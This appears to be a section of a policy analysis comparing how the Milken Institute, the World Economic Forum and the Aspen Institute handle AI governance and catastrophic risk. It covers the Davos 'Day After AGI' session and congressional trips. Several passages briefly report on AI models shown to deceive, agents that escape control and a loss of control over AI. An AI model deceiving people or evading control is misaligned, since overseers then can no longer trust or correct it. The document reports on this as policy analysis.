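The Institute had earlier planned to do more on AI governance. Its January 2025 prospectus, *Advanced Technologies Initiative*, asked funders to support a year of dinners, meetings and research. One of its four themes was the rules for AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, which should both sustain investment and "guard against nefarious actors". This is the closest the Institute came to a position on the misuse of AI. The prospectus called for "shared principles" between governments and companies but did not list any.

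The prospectus offered funders a closed roundtable at the 2025 Global Conference and a public poll. It also described planned working groups that would publish recommendations, and said the Institute "would explore" an "action compact", a set of commitments to come out of the roundtable.

The Milken Institute listed the roundtable in its conference programme, with Kornbluh as moderator. It was to be an off-the-record meeting of technology leaders on AI's economic benefits, a narrower subject than the "pressing issues" in AI promised in the prospectus.

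The poll is harder to trace. The series was in its fifth year in 2024, according to the Milken Institute, and in its seventh in 2026, so there was probably a 2025 edition, but whether it covered AI isn't established. The 2026 survey resembles the one in the prospectus but came out a year later than planned. According to the prospectus, supporters could "help us shape the development and rollout" of the poll. That would be a problem if the supporters sold AI, because the choice of questions strongly affects a poll's results. The 2026 press release names no sponsor and doesn't indicate that a donor influenced the questions.

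It is unclear whether the working groups met or anyone drafted the compact. The prospectus gave no date for either. The main AI section of the 2025 priorities linked to the prospectus, but in 2026 the link there went to *The Computing Imperative* instead. The initiative's regional theme survived in some form. The Milken Institute's *AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) describes another off-the-record session, with speakers from Salesforce and Microsoft, about regional technology hubs and the use of AI in public services.

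The Institute also appears to expect a lot from AI companies. In its description of the March 2026 panel on which Kornbluh spoke, it said that the answer to AI's strains on workers, energy and security would "almost certainly" not come from governments alone. It looked to new institutions that "forward-thinking AI companies" would create. A panel description isn't a policy position, but this one fits with the Institute's priorities, in which it asks almost nothing specific of those companies.

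### Comment letters and newborns' accounts

Comment letters are good evidence of a think tank's positions because agencies ask specific questions and usually publish the answers. The US government held two large consultations on AI in 2024 and 2025.

The Treasury's consultation, which was close to the Institute's specialty, asked about AI in financial services, including bias, privacy, harm to consumers and reliance on a few suppliers. Jensen and Laxton (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, report that the Treasury received 103 letters and that many respondents wanted consistent federal standards. In February 2025, the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should include. NITRD, the federal technology research program that helped run the White House consultation, posted 10,068 responses.

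Web searches found no Milken Institute letter to either consultation. The Institute may still have written to one or both, because the searches did not cover the Treasury's full docket and one letter among 10,068 would be easy to miss. If it did not write to the Treasury, that is odd, because the Treasury consultation opened in the same year that the Institute said it was offering recommendations on regulatory frameworks for AI.

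The Institute has taken part in the debate over digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. The passage in its 2026 priorities booklet that promises recommendations on both AI and digital assets links to a 2025 comment letter on a Senate Banking Committee draft bill and to congressional testimony, both about digital assets. The booklet also links to a letter on health technology, where AI could well have come up.

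The Institute can point to a bigger success with Invest America accounts. Under this plan, the government opens an investment account for every American newborn and puts $1,000 into a broad fund of US companies. The Institute supported "government-seeded newborn investment accounts" in its 2025 priorities, and the accounts became law that July. In its 2026 priorities, the Institute says that its report on the accounts was "instrumental in building support" for them.

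The Institute stated its position before a matching law passed. But its report examined an existing proposal, and the claim that the Institute influenced the law comes from the Institute itself. The accounts could matter for AI because shareholders would gain if the technology moved income from wages to profits, but the Institute doesn't present them as AI policy.

### Catastrophic risk and adoption

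No position on catastrophic risk from AI was found in the AI passages of the three sets of priorities, *The Computing Imperative*, the prospectus or the poll's press release. Musil and colleagues come closest in a short passage on artificial general intelligence, which they wrote could be "decades or centuries away". They noted that some people expected it within two to five years, and said the country should prepare for that possibility, "however slim", through a flexible education system that includes ethics and the humanities. They don't discuss whether people could lose control of artificial general intelligence.

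The Institute's work on pandemics may be more useful for reducing AI risk than anything it has published on AI. In its 2024 priorities, it called for early-warning systems to catch diseases as they pass from animals to people, and in the 2025 edition it asked for connected data and steady funding. Some of these systems could also help detect a virus designed with AI. But the Institute did not make that connection, and in 2026 it narrowed the corresponding section to drug-resistant infections.

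We found no case of a government adopting one of the Institute's AI recommendations. Two federal measures from 2025 match what *The Computing Imperative* supports. Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, now cover shorter courses, and the Trump administration set a target of one million active apprentices. Both came before the report, which describes them as existing policy.

The one sign of interest from a funder came at the session on the future of work, where Dalila Wilson-Scott of Comcast said that CodePath was one of the company's partners and that "we're working with Milken to get deeper into their work". Wilson-Scott didn't say whether the report had anything to do with it.

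## How it compares with Davos and Aspen as a forum on AI

The World Economic Forum and the Aspen Institute have both gone further than the Milken Institute in addressing catastrophic risk from AI. In January 2026, the Forum had the heads of two leading AI laboratories discuss it in public. In April, Aspen arranged several days of private meetings on AI for members of Congress, and one scheduled speaker came from a research center on existential risk.

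The World Economic Forum is a Swiss nonprofit that brings about 3,000 political leaders, executives, academics and campaigners to Davos each January. Large companies cover most of its costs through membership and partnership fees.

The Aspen Institute is an American nonprofit, founded in 1949, that runs leadership seminars, policy programs and public events such as the Aspen Ideas Festival and the Aspen Security Forum. Foundations, individual donors, companies and attendees fund it, and its congressional program has stricter funding rules.

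### What the laboratory heads said at Davos

The Davos session was called "The Day After AGI". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took questions for half an hour from Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei says AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, or a little longer. Hassabis kept to his earlier forecast of a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade. He pointed out that it is easy to check whether a computer program works, but testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment.

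While describing an essay he was writing, Amodei mentioned the dangers of losing control of highly autonomous systems, bioterrorism, misuse by authoritarian governments and lost jobs. Minton Beddoes later asked about models that had proved capable of deception. Amodei said Anthropic documents such behavior and looks inside its models for the cause. He and Hassabis both thought people could solve the problem, but Hassabis called it "very tractable" only if researchers had enough time, and said a race between rival projects would make it much harder.

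Hassabis said it might be good to go a little slower, and Amodei said he wished they had Hassabis's five to ten years. "Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes told him. Amodei replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

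He didn't explain what they would agree to or how they would get other American companies to go along. He also has a commercial interest in chip controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Still, he and Hassabis discussed the loss of control itself, which Jensen Huang didn't do when Becky Quick asked him about it at the Global Conference.

An audience member whose company builds data centers in space asked whether the best argument for pessimism was the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, since their own technology may have destroyed them. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis answered that, if so, we should see the aliens' machines spreading across the galaxy. This is a fair reply about machines that outlive their makers and spread, but it doesn't cover a technology that kills its makers and then stops, such as an engineered virus.

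Press coverage made Amodei sound more certain than he was in this session. Fortune (2026) reported that he told a Davos audience AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. In the transcript, he says that models "might" be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work, and his forecast about job losses is for entry-level jobs. He may have made stronger claims elsewhere in Davos.

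The moderator was the only person on the stage who was independent of the AI industry. But the Forum has also given outside critics a platform. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers, was a guest at a 2025 Davos session on whether artificial general intelligence would be, in the World Economic Forum's words, "a threat to the very fabric of humanity".

### The Forum's research and its consultants

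Bengio also co-chairs the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence, whose page lists five papers from October 2025 to July 2026. One, published in April, is about AI agents that deceive people or escape their control, and has recommendations for developers, the companies that use their products, and policymakers. Another argues that governments should prepare now instead of waiting for experts to agree on a date. The council is temporary and its members come from outside the Forum, so its recommendations aren't necessarily the Forum's own. Still, the Milken Institute has published nothing comparable on the loss of control.

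The World Economic Forum's best-known publication is its yearly survey of global risks. The *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th out of 33 risks over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the biggest rise of any risk. The Forum received 1,564 responses from its network in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of them. The ranking is based on average severity scores, on a scale of one to seven, from the 1,105 respondents who rated at least one risk. On a separate question about which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4 percent chose AI, which put it eighth.

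Fifth place doesn't necessarily mean that respondents feared a catastrophe, because the category covers everything from unemployment to bioweapons. In the chapter on AI, the World Economic Forum calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies", but gives it only two paragraphs and leaves it out of the three dangers highlighted at the top. Much of the chapter's advice is about retraining workers and supporting those who lose their jobs, which is close to the Milken Institute's position. The Forum also calls for minimum safety standards, and says these would need cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons.

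The Forum's largest AI program, the AI Global Alliance, is mainly about getting organizations to use the technology. It is apparently the same program that the World Economic Forum (2024) called the AI Governance Alliance in January 2024. The Forum claims more than 600 member organizations on its *AI Global Alliance* page and more than 500 on its *About the AI Global Alliance* page. One of the program's seven tracks covers regulation, and another covers technical guardrails for the most advanced models. The other five cover industry, national competitiveness, companies built around AI, energy, and recognition for businesses that have used AI successfully.

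Each of the ten reports that the Alliance released between September 2025 and June 2026 had a consulting firm as a partner, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* page. The firms were Accenture, Bain, Capgemini and Kearney, which sell advice to companies adopting AI. CodePath had a similar interest in the Milken Institute's report on computing education.

Some of this work is useful for safety anyway. One report written with Capgemini proposes giving each AI agent a profile that sets out what the agent may do and makes its actions easy to audit. That could help prevent mistakes like the double purchase that Jo Jagadish of TD Bank worried about. None of the AI passages in the Milken Institute's policy priorities is as specific.

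### Aspen's meetings for Congress

Most of Aspen's public work on AI comes from Aspen Digital, its technology program, and concerns practical problems. Aspen Digital has studied how emergency managers could use AI in natural disasters. It also offers a free three-month course, described in *Rising Civic AI Leaders*, for AI specialists who have just joined the government and find it slower than the private sector. Another Aspen program advises companies. The Aspen Institute's *Are You Ready for the AI Reckoning* (2025) recommends that companies measure the harm their use of AI does to others, including environmental harm.

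Aspen's private meetings for members of Congress probably matter more for AI policy. The schedule for the Aspen Institute's *AI and the Shape of Global Power* (2026) lists 11 House members traveling to Bellagio, on Lake Como in Italy, from April 6 to 11. Jay Obernolte, who had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, was among them. Aspen offered business-class flights and, in the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026), estimated lodging at $1,324 and meals at $468 per member. Everything was off the record, and Aspen barred journalists, lobbyists and congressional staff.

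The speakers on the agenda included the heads of policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, a former director of the National Security Agency, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who was to discuss AI governance and risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but his session was about China. No session on the agenda was specifically about losing control of AI. Aspen's invitation gave the subject as "Securing U.S. Advantage in an Era of Evolving AI", which is much like the strategy Michael Kratsios presented at the Global Conference in 2025.

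An earlier trip, to Spain in May 2025, came closer to the subject of AI risk. The agenda in the House Committee on Ethics' *Traveler Form* schedules Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak before dinner on the "Software Singularity", a point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. The committee had cleared Ted Lieu, the other leader of the House task force, to attend.

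After each conference, Aspen publishes a collection of the experts' papers. Aspen Institute's *AI* (2024), for example, came out of an earlier Bellagio meeting subtitled "The Promise and the Peril". The public can read what the experts argued, but not how the lawmakers responded. Aspen has a better chance of changing a legislator's mind than the Milken Institute does, because several days with 11 lawmakers allow more discussion than a conference of 4,500 people. However, an attendance list isn't evidence that any lawmaker voted differently as a result.

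Aspen's public events feature AI laboratories. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, Kaitlan Collins of CNN questioned Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic and Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI about national security, which was also the subject of much of the Bellagio meeting. The forum published a full transcript (Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025)).

### The three side by side

| | Milken Institute | World Economic Forum | Aspen Institute |
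|---|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Mostly investors and executives | Political leaders, executives, academics | Members of Congress at private conferences; a wider audience at public events |
| Who pays | Members, sponsors and donors | Mainly large companies | Foundations for the congressional program; a wider mix elsewhere |
| Who speaks on AI | Jensen Huang, investors, some critics such as Tristan Harris | Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; security officials; academics |
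| Standing AI program | Part of a finance portfolio | AI Global Alliance | Aspen Digital |
| What it publishes on AI | A report on computing education, a poll on jobs | Guides to adoption, a risk survey, papers on loss of control | Papers for Congress, advice for companies and public agencies |
| Catastrophic risk in public | Briefly, mostly when an interviewer asks | Yes, on stage and in print | Less prominent than national security |

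The table is unfair to the Milken Institute in at least two ways. The Global Conference is meant to bring investors together and Aspen's congressional program is meant to educate lawmakers, so Aspen naturally spends more time on what governments should do. The Davos session was also chosen because it featured laboratory heads, whereas the Milken Institute's 2026 sessions were counted across the whole programme. A similar count for Davos might also show that most AI sessions were about business.

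But an organization that serves investors can still work on AI risk. The Forum has published a guide to responsible AI for investors, written with the research arm of CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund. Many people in the Milken Institute's audience could use such a guide. They can also make safety testing a condition of funding an AI company, which an academic or a single member of Congress can't do.

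### Who sets the terms of the debate

The journalist Anand Giridharadas, who was an Aspen fellow, made the best-known criticism of such gatherings in a 2015 speech at Aspen and later in his book *Winners Take All* (2018). He argued that they follow an unwritten rule that people may ask the rich and powerful to do more good, but never to do less harm. He wasn't talking about AI, but the argument applies easily to it. Speakers at a conference can praise an AI company for retraining workers or helping to cure diseases without ever asking whether it should stop building something.

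Aspen generally answers worries about outside influence by saying that companies don't pay for its meetings with lawmakers. According to Aspen Institute's *Congressional Program*, the program takes money only from established philanthropic foundations, not from governments, corporations or special interests, and submits its conferences to the congressional ethics committees in advance. The funding rules address one route to influence, but not who gets to speak, which is closer to what worried Giridharadas. Aspen kept lobbyists out of Bellagio, but gave the policy chiefs of Anthropic and OpenAI a roundtable, a lunch and an afternoon of discussions with the members. Influencing governments is a large part of a policy chief's job, whether or not they are a registered lobbyist.

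Nonprofit funders also have views. The Center for Responsible Innovation co-sponsored the 2025 trip. Its president, Brad Carson, was on the panel about AI's energy use and was scheduled to close the conference with recommendations for policymakers. Carson favors stronger rules for AI, so any influence he had was probably contrary to what many AI companies want.

The Forum defends its approach by pointing to the range of people it brings together from industry, government, academia and civil society. There is good reason to include companies, which know things about their models that nobody else does. Amodei could talk about deceptive behavior at Davos because Anthropic had studied it. But it is a problem when only companies answer the questions. A journalist at Davos asked Amodei directly why he didn't slow down, the kind of question Giridharadas thought these events avoid. She didn't get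 much of an answer, and no independent researcher was beside him to press the point.
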